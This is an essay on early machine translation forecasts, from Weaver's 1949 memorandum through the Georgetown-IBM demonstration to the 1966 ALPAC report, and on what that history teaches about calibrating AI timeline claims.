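# What early machine translation forecasts can teach about judging AI timeline claims

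## Machine translation from 1949 to 1966, and what it means to calibrate a forecast

Machine translation (MT) is the use of computers to translate text from one human language to another. Research on it began in the United States around 1950, when computers were a few years old and did little besides arithmetic. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a small Russian-to-English program in New York, and the Georgetown linguist behind it thought working systems might be three to five years away. Funding followed, but in 1966 a committee advising the US government saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding for the field shrank.

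This history can help people judge forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), though it is easy to read too much into it. The forecasters were serious people with a working program, and they got the date wrong. Sceptics had argued with them from the start. Both sides published, so we can check what each expected and why.

### From Weaver's memorandum to the 1954 demonstration

Machine translation started with Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. In March 1947 Weaver asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whether a computer might translate. Weaver thought even an "inelegant (but intelligible)" version of scientific texts would be worth having. Wiener answered that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to look hopeful.

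Weaver's twelve-page memorandum *Translation* (1949) proposed four approaches to machine translation. The first was to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "fast" by looking at some number of words on either side of it. The second was to exploit whatever is logical in language, since a recent theorem suggested that a suitably built computer can draw any valid conclusion from a finite set of premises. The third was to treat a Russian article as English in code and use the statistical methods that had broken wartime ciphers. The fourth, which Weaver liked best, was to look for a structure common to all languages and translate through it. The memorandum doesn't predict when any of them would succeed. Weaver did consider "perfect" translation almost surely unattainable and translation with some stated percentage of error almost surely attainable, a distinction that matters for what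 came later.

The memorandum went to about 30 acquaintances, according to Hutchins (1999) in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*. Projects soon began at the University of Washington, the University of California at Los Angeles and MIT. In 1951 MIT appointed the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who became the first person paid to work on the problem full time. He toured the existing groups, and in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1951) he already took it as a fact that accurate translation without human help was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and urged people to aim lower.

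In June 1952 Bar-Hillel brought nearly everyone active in the field to a conference at MIT. Reynolds (1954), an IBM engineer who attended, reported in *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* that the participants generally agreed MT was feasible. In Reynolds's account, the computer engineers described the engineering difficulties, the linguists the linguistic ones, and the psychologists and philosophers theirs. Each group then agreed that adequate translations could come in the near future if the other two did their work, so every expert's optimism depended on the parts of the problem that expert knew least about.

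Leon Dostert, who headed Georgetown's language institute, was sceptical of machine translation until he attended that conference. According to Hutchins, in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Dostert argued that the field needed a public demonstration to attract money. The result was the Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 7 January 1954, in which an IBM 701 computer translated selected Russian sentences into English using a 250-word vocabulary and six rules. IBM called the event an unqualified success in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), which also printed Dostert's forecast. Hutchins thinks the demonstration had little scientific value, but credits it with starting large-scale funding in the United States and prompting new projects abroad, notably in the Soviet Union.

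### Growth, and the demand for Russian science in English

Machine translation research grew steeply in the 1950s. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in June 1952 the world had the equivalent of about three full-time MT researchers, who spent not much more than $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958, he estimated, there were 200 to 250 researchers spending $3 million a year, about half of it American. These are one well-informed person's estimates, and the Soviet part is guesswork, but the growth would still be steep if they were off by a factor of two.

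Soviet research began in 1955. The next year the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced that its BESM computer had translated English into Russian, and acknowledged a debt to the Georgetown–IBM work. In *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research*, Dostert (1957) remarked that this announcement "was not unrelated to" a renewal of American support, and Georgetown received a substantial National Science Foundation grant that June. In *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation*, the historian Michael Gordin describes the two countries' programmes as explicitly competing, and each side used the other's progress to argue for funding. Nobody in Washington knew how large the Soviet effort was. A Moscow conference in May 1958 reportedly drew 347 people from 79 institutions, though Bar-Hillel pointed out that they may not all have worked on MT. Dostert, who needed funding for his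 own project, told Congress in 1960 that between 700 and 1,000 Soviet specialists were working on it.

Early machine translation researchers focused on Russian because it was important to science and few Americans knew it. *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (Physics Today, 2017), an account of another of Gordin's histories, reports that a 1948 study found a third of the scientific papers in languages other than English were in Russian, and that only 17 American high schools taught the language in 1947. Most American scientists could manage French and German with difficulty, but very few could read Russian at all, as Yngve (1956), who led the MIT group after Bar-Hillel, observed.

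The intelligence agencies cared most. Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), wrote in 1956 that national security would benefit from having Soviet technical literature in English as soon as possible after publication. *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), a report by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, collected the agencies' reasons. In it, the CIA estimated the available Russian scientific and technical literature at about 780 million words a year. Human translators were putting about 53 million of those words, or roughly 7%, into English. The Air Force complained that it had to wait five to eight months before it could use foreign publications.

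The 93% gap is real, but it measures untranslated material rather than unmet need. Dostert had told the 1952 conference that there was no shortage of translators outside certain specialised fields, apparently because the workload adjusted to the number available. The government's advisers later made the same point much more forcefully.

By then the most prominent critic was Bar-Hillel, an insider. Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey described the early feeling that a working system was close as an understandable illusion, since researchers had quickly solved many problems without noticing that these were the easy ones. Bar-Hillel also argued that machines would never match the quality of human translation without human help, and recommended that the field build partnerships between machines and human editors.

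In October 1963 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which had set up a joint group to coordinate the research, asked for outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines*, came out in November 1966 and concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Hutchins (2014) judges in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the report virtually ended American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

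### Useful translation and translation as good as a person's

Whether the forecasters of the 1950s failed, and how badly, depends on what they were forecasting. Bar-Hillel called the highest target fully automatic high-quality translation, or FAHQT. "Fully automatic" means that no person edits the output. "High quality" means as good as the work of an average qualified translator. Bar-Hillel added that human translators make mistakes too and that the comparison is between averages, so FAHQT does not require perfection.

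In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's output before anyone uses it. In Bar-Hillel's original 1951 scheme, the post-editor needed to know only the language of the translation. The machine would offer several English words for an ambiguous foreign one, and the editor would pick the one that fitted and smooth the style. The scheme was attractive because bilingual experts were scarce.

ALPAC printed unedited translations of a Russian article on space biology by four MT systems of the mid-1960s, and they show how far apart the targets are. The US Air Force's system listed the seeds that had flown in space as "wheat, pea, onion/bow, pine, beans, radish, carrot". The Russian word *luk* means both an onion and an archer's bow, so the program printed both. A biologist would quickly see which was meant. Later, the same output has "cages of different fabrics in culture", where another system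 has "cells of the different tissues". A biologist who knows about cell culture might work that out too. But the Air Force's version also reports that the experimenters determined "contents gray-fineness in blood". Another system's output shows that the substance was serotonin, which an English reader or a post-editor who knows no Russian would have little chance of working out from the Air Force's version.

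This output is useful to someone at the CIA who wants to know whether the article deserves a proper translation, because it is clear that the article is about the effects of spaceflight and radiation on animals and plants, and which ones. It is not useful to a physiologist who wants to know what the experimenters measured, and it is nowhere near FAHQT. The same output could therefore make a forecast of "useful translation" true for the first reader and false for the second.

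People at the time knew this and still switched between the targets. Paul Borel, an assistant director of the CIA, testified that the agency's immediate need was a usable product that "might well be far short of a perfect translation" (Borel (1960), in *Machine Translation*). Bar-Hillel doubted that scientists would accept anything below the existing average standard of human work. ALPAC included both targets in one sentence, describing the field's practical goal as English text that was useful, accurate and readable, and ultimately indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing. It also reserved the term "machine translation" for output that no person had edited, so a post-edited system did not count as MT, however many people found its output worth reading.

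### What it takes to score a forecast

A timeline claim is a statement about when AI will reach a stated ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. An example is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2030 a computer will translate a technical manual as well as a qualified translator." Dostert's 1954 forecast is also a timeline claim, though it included no numerical probability.

To judge whether such a claim came true, people need a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance. "Useful translation of Russian science by January 1959" lacks one. In a workable version, someone outside the project might pick twenty Russian chemistry papers at random. One group of chemists would read the unedited machine output, and a second group would read human translations. The forecast would come true if the first group answered at least 90% as many questions about the papers correctly as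 the second. People can dispute the 90%, but they have to do so beforehand, because afterwards each side will tend to remember the threshold that suits it.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. Suppose Anna gives each of ten events a probability of 80%, and eight of them happen. On this evidence, she is well calibrated. Ben also gives ten events 80% each, but only four happen. He is overconfident, and a listener would do better to treat his 80% as something like 40%. Ten forecasts are few, so a little of the difference may be luck, but a well-calibrated forecaster would very rarely see only four of ten such events happen.

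Two of Anna's ten forecasts still failed. A critic who had read a detailed history of one of those two, and nothing about the other nine, might well mistake Anna for Ben. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so a single case doesn't reveal it. The exception is a forecast made with near certainty, where one miss is strong evidence of poor calibration, but Dostert worded his forecast more cautiously than that.

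This is why forecasters look for a reference class, the set of past cases that they treat as similar to the one in front of them. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Imagine twenty past occasions on which researchers, soon after a first demonstration, promised a working product within five years, and suppose the product arrived on time in five of them. The base rate of success is then 25%, and it makes a sensible starting point for the twenty-first promise, which the forecaster can adjust for whatever is special about it. (The numbers are invented.)

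The hard part of using machine translation to calibrate a forecast is choosing the reference class. Machine translation in 1954 can be described as a forecast by people whose funding depended on it, an extrapolation from a small and carefully selected test, an attempt to automate skilled work with language, or a government programme driven by rivalry with the Soviet Union. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in all of them. A forecaster who uses the episode alone has a reference class with one member and a success rate of zero, which nobody should apply to the next case.

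The failure of early machine translation forecasts is only one case, so its value as evidence lies mostly in how well it is documented. A forecaster in 2026 can use the records to ask which mistakes produced the wrong date, and whether people who make AI timeline claims today could make the same ones.

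## Recording what researchers forecast

Later writers have distorted the best-known machine translation forecast, so anyone who wants to learn from the episode has to read the original wording. Much of it survives in newspapers, journals and testimony to Congress. Some forecasts survive only in a reporter's paraphrase or an opponent's account, which deserve less trust than signed papers.

### The forecasts of January 1954

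Dostert spoke at IBM's headquarters to scientists, government officials and journalists. Two months later the Journal of the Franklin Institute printed his words in *Electronic Translation* (1954), a notice that largely copies IBM's press release. He predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic conversion of meaning between languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He limited the prediction to "important functional areas of several languages", and stressed that nobody could yet put "a Russian book at one end" and get an English one out.

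The main estimate is therefore five years, or January 1959, and three years is the optimistic one. "May well be" suggests that Dostert thought success more likely than not, though any exact probability would be a guess. He probably meant technical subjects by "functional areas", because he expected translation to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language only after experience with those. He was much less guarded about feasibility, which he called "definitely established".

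The forecast doesn't specify how good the translations would be or whether a person would edit them. Dostert probably had unedited output in mind. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that Dostert wrote a year later that the experiment had produced "authentic, and clear translation" and that the need for editing "has not been verified". He allowed only for some stylistic revision, which human translations also get.

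Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM would now design a computer specifically for translating, and that Cuthbert Hurd, who directed IBM's applied science division, expected it within three to five years. According to Plumb, the Georgetown linguists thought they could finish their side of the work, which he called the "literary" end, by then. The linguists' forecast is bolder than Dostert's statement, since it has no "may well be" and isn't limited to certain subjects. It is also probably a reporter's summary of an IBM manager's account of what the linguists believed.

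Dostert also estimated how much work remained. The journal reported that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as 100 rules, while nearly all the newspapers reported that 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. The 20,000-word figure isn't in the press release, and Hutchins presumes that Dostert gave it in answer to journalists' questions. Two years earlier, in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) had left open whether the statement was Dostert's at all.

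Whoever made the estimate, it makes sense only if the first few rules had already captured most of what mattered. The demonstration used six rules for 250 words, or about 42 words per rule. With 100 rules for 20,000 words, each rule would have to cover 200 words. Dostert did expect the original six rules to "remain basic" however many others his group added.

Some newspapers went further than the speakers. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints a Christian Science Monitor report in which IBM and Georgetown expect, within a few years, a number of machines "translating all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch". Two days later, the newspaper's editorial writers pointed out that 250 words were far fewer than the several hundred thousand in a language. A New York Herald Tribune reporter wrote that the computer would eventually handle a sentence about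 a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. No other newspaper reported this prediction, and Hutchins suspects that the reporter made it up.

But ordinary newspaper readers could also find careful reports of what Dostert had predicted. Gabbett (1954), in the Washington Times Herald, quoted his forecast with its hedges and the remark about the Russian book. A week later, a regional paper, the Jamestown Post-Journal, did the same in *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954).

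### Before and after the demonstration

Other researchers made confident claims before Dostert did. In *Machine Translation*, an article for computer engineers, Bar-Hillel (1953) reviewed two papers of that year from the University of California at Los Angeles. In one, Kenneth Harper argued that machine translation of scientific Russian was immediately feasible, and that a vocabulary of about 3,000 words would be enough for mathematical papers. In the other, Victor Oswald and Richard Lawson, who had worked on German papers about brain surgery, wrote that the major linguistic problems of practical machine translation "can now be regarded as solved". Bar-Hillel found Harper convincing but thought Oswald and Lawson had gone beyond their evidence.

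Bar-Hillel was pessimistic about full automation but optimistic about nearly everything short of it. In the 1953 article he repeated the view from his 1951 survey (finished in January 1952) that accurate translation without human help was "out of the question in the near future". He also said he was convinced that "within a decade, at most", the field would have made substantial achievements. That gives a deadline of 1963, but the target is so vague that almost any progress would meet it.

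When other MT groups read about the demonstration in January 1954, they were "disparaging or dismissive", according to Hutchins. Many learned only from the newspapers that Dostert had a project. They objected to his announcing research through the press, and to the publicity for a system that was obviously incomplete. They also suspected that the supposed translations were whole sentences stored in the computer. Their complaints were about the system and its promotion, not the five-year date. Hutchins was writing fifty years later, but Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, confirms that the demonstration proved nothing to the small group of experts.

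Dostert made some effort to lower expectations. He called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. In October 1955 the linguist Jacob Ornstein warned readers of Science that the publicity had made the problems look largely solved when much remained to be done. Hutchins reports that Ornstein also said Dostert kept repeating the comparison to restrain the enthusiasm. The comparison presents the demonstration as only a first step, but it also implies that practical machine translation will follow, as airliners followed the first flight.

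By the late 1950s other people were making the boldest forecasts. The main source for these is a survey that Bar-Hillel wrote in April 1959, after visiting almost all the major American centres, and published in 1960. Erwin Reifler, who led the University of Washington group, said in an August 1957 talk that he expected the remaining linguistic problems to be solved before very long "for a number of important languages". He also expected a device that could read a whole printed page at a glance "in about two years". Bar-Hillel called such prophecies dangerous. The best estimates he knew in 1959 were that a reliable print reader was another five years away.

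The most extreme claim came from Georgetown, where Ariadne Lukjanow led one of four subgroups and worked on Russian chemistry texts. Bar-Hillel reports that her subgroup thought FAHQT from Russian into English was attainable in the near future. FAHQT is his own term, so the subgroup may have promised something slightly different. A newspaper quoted Lukjanow directly in April 1959, after a meeting of the American Chemical Society. She said her program's translation of a randomly chosen article proved that machine translation was "no longer a theory but an accomplished fact". Dostert had also used the phrase "accomplished fact" in 1954, but qualified it with "may well be".

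Bar-Hillel judged the claim "definitely false". He hadn't attended the subgroup's demonstration and knew little Russian, so he relied on someone who had compared the output with the original. But he had good reason to be suspicious, because the subgroup had neither published its program nor let outsiders choose a large and varied set of test texts. Forecasts differed even within Georgetown. Another subgroup, under Michael Zarechnak, claimed much less and planned to use a post-editor for high-quality work.

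Bar-Hillel judged that most groups had by then realised, "sometimes very reluctantly", that fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) was not close. The MIT group was still working towards it, but wrote only that it would "eventually" be possible. Bar-Hillel now went further and argued that FAHQT was unattainable.

Bar-Hillel, the field's leading sceptic, was more hopeful about post-editing, though this is easy to miss if one reads only his attacks on FAHQT. He thought that a machine and a post-editor could compete commercially with human translators after two or three years of concentrated effort, given a computer with twice the efficiency for its cost and the pooled knowledge of all the Russian-to-English groups. He admitted that this belief was "somewhat irrational", and three years later he had mostly dropped it. In his 1962 article for the general readers of the Times Literary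 Supplement, he wrote that no such partnership was economically feasible, or likely to become so soon unless researchers gave the division of labour much more thought.

### What Congress heard in 1960

Congress's four days of hearings on machine translation in May 1960 are the best single sample of opinion from the period. The witnesses came from the agencies that funded the research and the projects that received the money, and both had reasons to sound hopeful. Even so, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics reported that most witnesses found it very difficult to say when an operational system would arrive. The only optimistic estimate was sometime in 1961.

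The committee did not say whose estimate this was. It probably came from the Air Force programme. Contractors for the programme were building a print reader, a dictionary machine and an automatic printer, and the programme planned to combine and demonstrate them by the fall of 1961. The combined equipment could be ready by that date and still produce poor translations.

Yngve (1960), in *Mechanical Translation Research*, gave the committee the clearest negative forecast. He said twice that he knew of no existing or proposed system that could deliver adequate translations "in the next few years". He defined "adequate" as competitive with human translations, which makes his forecast unusually easy to check. He expected prospective customers to say that 90% or 95% accuracy would satisfy them, but thought the field could not yet realistically reach even 50%. He still thought machine translation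 was worth pursuing through long basic research, though in a letter that ALPAC printed in 1966 he called the date anybody's guess.

Other witnesses were similarly cautious. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards expected that storing everything a human translator draws on would remain prohibitively expensive "for many decades to come". Burton Adkinson of the National Science Foundation saw a strong possibility that computers would one day translate without human help, but wanted much more research into whether they could and whether it would be affordable. The Army's witness warned that its project at the University of Texas would not bring quick results.

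The CIA was more relaxed. Borel gave no date for a working system, but he told the committee that he was "not too concerned about the technical problems" and that solutions would come. The agency was considering a large operational test for the following fiscal year, and Borel wanted people to start deciding who would run a translation service once one existed. Some of this confidence again came from experts on machinery, although the project's hardest problems were linguistic. In a 1956 letter, Allen Dulles had written that leaders in electronic research assured him unsolved technological problems "need not stand in the way" of rapid development once the linguistic research had started.

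Hutchins judges that the Department of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the CIA all accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically. The 1960 testimony supports this for the CIA, but hardly for the Army. The House Committee on Science and Astronautics went well beyond the testimony it had heard. Most witnesses had declined to name a date, but the committee concluded that the country would need a national machine translation centre "in the near future".

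### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the main forecasts in chronological order. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the last column shows the equivalent calendar date.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Target | Wording and hedges | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1949 | Weaver, to about 30 acquaintances | Translation with a stated percentage of error | Almost surely attainable; perfection almost surely not | None |
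| "1951" (January 1952) | Bar-Hillel, to MT researchers | Accurate translation without human help | Out of reach | Not in the foreseeable future |
| 1953 | Bar-Hillel, to computer engineers | "Substantial achievements" towards MT | "Convinced" | 1963 at the latest |
| January 1954 | Dostert, to scientists, officials and press, in *Electronic Translation* | Conversion of meaning in "important functional areas of several languages" | "May well be"; no whole books yet | January 1959, "perhaps" January 1957 |
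| January 1954 | Hurd, to the press, as paraphrased by Plumb | A computer designed for translating | "Should be ready" | 1957 to 1959 |
| January 1954 | Dostert, probably to journalists, according to Hutchins | Rules needed for 20,000 words | About 100 | None |
| August 1957 | Reifler, in a talk quoted by Bar-Hillel | A device that reads a whole printed page | "In about two years" | August 1959 |
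| By April 1959 | Lukjanow's subgroup, as reported by Bar-Hillel | FAHQT from Russian into English | Attainable; no hedge recorded | "Near future" |
| April 1959 | Bar-Hillel, to computer specialists | Post-edited translation that competes commercially | "Somewhat irrational"; needs better hardware and pooled effort | 2 to 3 years of concentrated work |
| May 1960 | Yngve, to Congress | Translation competitive with human work | "I know of no system" | Not "in the next few years" |
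| May 1960 | Borel, to Congress | A working MT service | Solutions "will be forthcoming" | None |
| 1960 | Air Force programme, as reported by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics | Print reader, dictionary machine and printer working together | "Expected" | Fall 1961 |
| April 1962 | Bar-Hillel, to general readers | Complete automation of translation | "Wholly utopian" | Never |
| 1966 | Yngve, in a letter printed by ALPAC | Adequate machine translation | Anybody's guess | None |

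Several of these forecasts are compatible despite their conflicting tones. Dostert's 1954 forecast about technical subjects and Bar-Hillel's about accurate unaided translation in general could both have been right. In 1960, Bar-Hillel and Yngve agreed that high-quality translation was not close, but Yngve hoped research would eventually achieve it, while Bar-Hillel had ruled it out.

The difference between "not soon" and "never" also explains why Bar-Hillel's reports seem to contradict each other. His 1960 survey found that most groups had accepted that FAHQT was not close, yet in 1962 he described the pessimists as "a small but apparently growing minority". The pessimists he counted in 1962 thought that fully automatic translation would never match a qualified translator. Most researchers who had given up on an early date had not gone that far.

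### How the forecast became "a solved problem"

Retellings of Dostert's forecast have become bolder over time. In 1994, Hutchins summarised the newspaper reports as optimism about "working systems in the next three to five years", which is fair but omits the restriction to certain subjects. In his longer account, finished in 2006, he wrote that systems "capable of translating almost everything" were expected within five years, and supported this with Dostert's statement, which doesn't go nearly that far. History of Information's *The First Public Demonstration of Machine Translation Occurs*, an online reference work that cites this account, says some of the participants claimed that within three to five years machine translation "would be a solved problem".

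The retelling changes almost every part of the sentence. It replaces "may well be" with "would be", expands "important functional areas of several languages" to machine translation as a whole, and attributes the forecast to several participants instead of one linguist. Dostert said five years, then "perhaps" three, but the retelling gives a range that starts at three and treats both numbers equally.

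The online retelling has some basis. Plumb reported that the Georgetown linguists expected to complete their side of the work in three to five years, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that they expected to solve the linguistic problem. A year earlier, Oswald and Lawson in Los Angeles had used the word "solved", but they were writing about practical translation within narrow fields. The retelling seems to combine what several people said into a claim that none of them is on record as making.

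Dostert named some difficulties to the press on the day. Without them, "a solved problem by 1959" is easy to ridicule, and anyone who uses the episode to judge other forecasts could conclude that the forecasters had noticed no difficulties. His hedges also make his forecast harder to refute, because he never specified which functional areas were important or how good the translations had to be.

### How optimistic the field was

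The surviving forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was, because people who doubt that something will come soon seldom name a date, and newspapers seldom quote them. Nearly all the early dates in the table come from Dostert's project with IBM and from the Air Force's programme, which relied on IBM for its translating machine and on Reifler's group for its dictionary, so the forecasters were mostly predicting the success of their own systems.

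Optimism about timing was nevertheless common at first. Participants in the 1952 conference were conditionally optimistic, and Bar-Hillel later admitted that "many of us" had held hopes that turned out to be largely unrealisable. By 1959, according to him, most groups had stopped expecting FAHQT soon. He was campaigning for that conclusion and may have overstated the agreement. But most of the witnesses in 1960 also refused to name a date, although they were not his allies and most of them depended on continued funding or had approved it.

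Researchers as a group were too optimistic about dates in the early 1950s, but they had largely corrected this before ALPAC existed. Most still believed that full automation would come eventually, which is a much weaker claim than predicting when. Dostert was more hopeful than his colleagues in 1954, but he hedged. In 1959 Lukjanow announced without hedging that machine translation had already arrived, and in 1966 ALPAC reported that it had not.

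## What the 1954 demonstration showed

When Dostert made his forecast, he could point to one small working program. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, designed its translation rules, and Peter Sheridan, a mathematician at IBM, turned them into about 2,400 machine instructions. The rules, part of the program's dictionary and most of its sentences survive, so anyone can work through them by hand and see how much the program supported the forecast.

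### How the program translated a sentence

The dictionary had about 250 entries. Some were whole Russian words, and others were stems or endings, because Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition. *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (Sheridan, 1955) reports that each entry offered at most two English equivalents and had room for three numerical codes.

Garvin (1967), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, explains how to read the codes. A code beginning with 1 marks a point where the program must make a decision, and a code beginning with 2 is a cue for the program to find in a neighbouring entry. In both, the second digit is the rule number. In codes beginning with 2, the third digit, if there is one, determines which English equivalent to choose. For example, an entry with the code 121 triggers rule 2, and a 222 on the next entry makes the program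 choose the second equivalent.

The rules were public within weeks, because Macdonald (1954), in *Language Translation by Machine*, printed all six for the readers of a computing magazine. In simplified form they are:

| Rule | Where the program checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous word, for 21 | If 21 is there, swap the two words; if not, keep the order |
| 2 | Next entry, for 221 or 222 | 221: first equivalent; 222: second equivalent |
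| 3 | Previous entry or word, for 23 | If 23 is there, second equivalent in the same order; if not, first equivalent, placed in front of the previous item |
| 4 | Previous entry or word, for 241 or 242 | 241: first equivalent; 242: second equivalent |
| 5 | Next word, for 25 | If 25 is there, second equivalent; if not, first |
| 6 | Nowhere | First equivalent in the same order |

One of the demonstration's sentences was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The Russian begins *vyelyichyina ugla* and ends *k radyiusu*, in Georgetown's spelling. The first word has only one equivalent and no codes, so rule 6 prints "magnitude". The program then splits *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. These are the entries for the two phrases, along with one other ending, *-ya*:

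| Entry | First equivalent | Second equivalent | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ugl-* | coal | angle | 121, 25 |
| *-a* | of | (blank) | 131, 222, 25 |
| *-ya* | of | (blank) | 131, 221, 25 |
| *k* | to | for | 121, 23 |
| *radyius-* | radius | (none) | 221 |
| *-u* | to | (blank) | 131 |

The 121 on *ugl-* triggers rule 2, so the program checks the next entry, *-a*, finds 222 there, and chooses the second equivalent of *ugl-*, "angle". The ending's own decision code, 131, triggers rule 3. The program checks *ugl-* for a 23, doesn't find one, and so chooses "of" and puts it before "angle". The output so far is "magnitude of angle". If the Russian word had been *uglya*, the ending *-ya* would have supplied 221 instead, and the program would have printed "of coal".

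Hutchins points out that Russian has separate words for "coal" and "angle", and that they were already spelled differently in the forms the program had to translate (*uglya* and *ugla*). The program made them ambiguous by cutting off their endings. It would not have had to choose between the two meanings if its dictionary had listed both forms as whole words. Newspapers nevertheless presented the choice as a machine working out a meaning from context.

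The choice at the end of the sentence is more genuine, because *k* can mean "to", "for" and several other things. The code 221 on *radyius-* triggers rule 2, which selects "to". The ending *-u* could also be translated as "to", which would make the sentence end "to to radius", but the code 23 on *k* triggers rule 3, which leaves the ending untranslated.

Whether the translation put "the" before a noun depended heavily on that noun's dictionary entry. Rule 5 puts "the" before "relation" because the next noun has an ending translated as "of". The noun after "magnitude" also has such an ending, but the entry for "magnitude" has no version with "the", so the sentence begins without it.

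Before Sheridan wrote any of the program, Dostert and Garvin tested the rules on people who knew no Russian. Macdonald reports that these volunteers looked up each word on cards, followed the instructions, and produced the correct English in about five minutes. Garvin later concluded that running the program on the computer "showed nothing about translation" that the written rules didn't already contain. It did show that a computer could run a substantial program for something other than numbers. Nobody had yet written one, and earlier work on machine translation had consisted of theory and simulations on paper or punched cards.

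### Sentences written to fit the program

The designers chose the test sentences. According to IBM, the linguists wrote the Russian sentences first, then placed the codes so that the right English would come out. Garvin says that when a correct choice would have needed a rule they hadn't written, they put a translation that suited the test sentences into the dictionary. For each Russian ending, they picked the English preposition that seemed most common. None of this was secret. Macdonald told his readers in February 1954 that the sentences stayed within the vocabulary and constructions "planned for".

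The designers also left out much of ordinary Russian. Hutchins reports, from a list by Georgetown's Michael Zarechnak, that there were no questions, negatives or compound sentences, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary stored whole verb forms with translations such as "they prepare", so the program did not have to work out tense or person. Russian has no articles, and Garvin mostly avoided having to supply them by choosing sentences whose English translations needed very few.

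The most serious restriction was that Garvin's rules, which checked neighbouring words as Weaver had suggested in 1949, had a range of only one word. They could not handle any choice that depended on a word further away, or any change of order beyond swapping neighbours.

The cues were crude even when they were only one word away. The verb *yavlyayetsya* is one of only two in the sample with a real ambiguity, and the dictionary translated it as either "appears" or "constitutes". Rule 4 chose between them by checking the code of the word before. "Vladimir" had the code 241, which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". "Understanding" had 242, which gave "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions". But each noun had a fixed code, regardless of the rest of the sentence. If the second sentence had begun with "Vladimir" instead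 of "International understanding", every word would still have been in the dictionary, but by these codes the program would have printed "Vladimir appears an important factor".

Plumb quotes Dostert as assuring reporters that the machine would balk and ring a bell at a misprint or an incoherent statement. A misprint is easy to catch because it isn't in the dictionary, but none of the six rules checks whether a sentence makes sense, in Russian or in English.

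### Chemistry sentences and showpieces

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Copper is obtained out of ore" and "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". If Garvin had added the Russian word for zinc with the same codes as copper, the program could have printed "Zinc is obtained out of ore" and "They obtain zinc out of ore" without a new rule. Garvin claimed that the whole system could be extended in this way, but Hutchins accepts the claim only for the chemistry sentences. Even those patterns covered a small part of what chemists write.

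The other dozen to twenty sentences covered politics, law, military affairs and other subjects. Garvin had designed their dictionary entries and codes for the demonstration. One sentence included a Russian gunnery term that literally means "angle of place of target". To get the English term, "angle of site", Garvin listed "site" as a second equivalent of "place" and a blank as a second equivalent of "target", then arranged the codes so that the program would select both. Hutchins calls the procedure "excessively complex, arbitrary and contrived". Adding words to the dictionary would not have made the procedure work for other sentences.

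These varied sentences were the ones that impressed the public. IBM highlighted three of them in its press release, including the ones about the angle and international understanding, and nearly all the newspapers quoted those three. Only twelve of the sixty or so sentences appeared in any report at the time. Readers therefore saw only part of a set that had already been selected, and the coverage favoured the sentences that gave the least evidence of what the program could do next.

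The published codes show that the computer assembled each translation from separate entries, so other groups were literally wrong to suspect that it had stored whole sentences. The difference matters for the chemistry sentences, because the same entries could be recombined, but much less for the showpieces, where Hutchins thinks the suspicion was justified.

### What Georgetown did with the design

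The best evidence about the design comes from the people who were paid to extend it. After the June 1956 grant, Georgetown assembled more than twenty researchers. Hutchins reports that they examined the 1954 program's coding for a few months and then decided to abandon it. Dostert's 1957 account suggests a less abrupt end. He admits that some of the operations had been ad hoc, but also describes several researchers who were still "following and amplifying" the technique, by then only for Russian noun phrases. Others at Georgetown were trying different methods, and the project eventually adopted one that analysed sentence structure, which the 1954 program had not attempted.

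The 1954 program was limited by its design as well as its small size. The Soviet program of 1956 was also small, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words in each language, and it too chose between translations by checking neighbouring words. But its dictionary recorded whether a word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, and its designers kept the rules of grammar separate from the entries for particular words. Hutchins judges that this design let them readily expand the program to new subjects, and they drew general principles from it that guided their later work. A spectator who saw only the output of the two programs could not have told which one could be developed further.

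### ALPAC's comparison of 1954 with 1964

The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of ALPAC's 1966 report, prints eleven sentences from the 1954 experiment below the four translations of the space biology article, which were made after November 1964. It remarks that the 1954 sentences are more readable.

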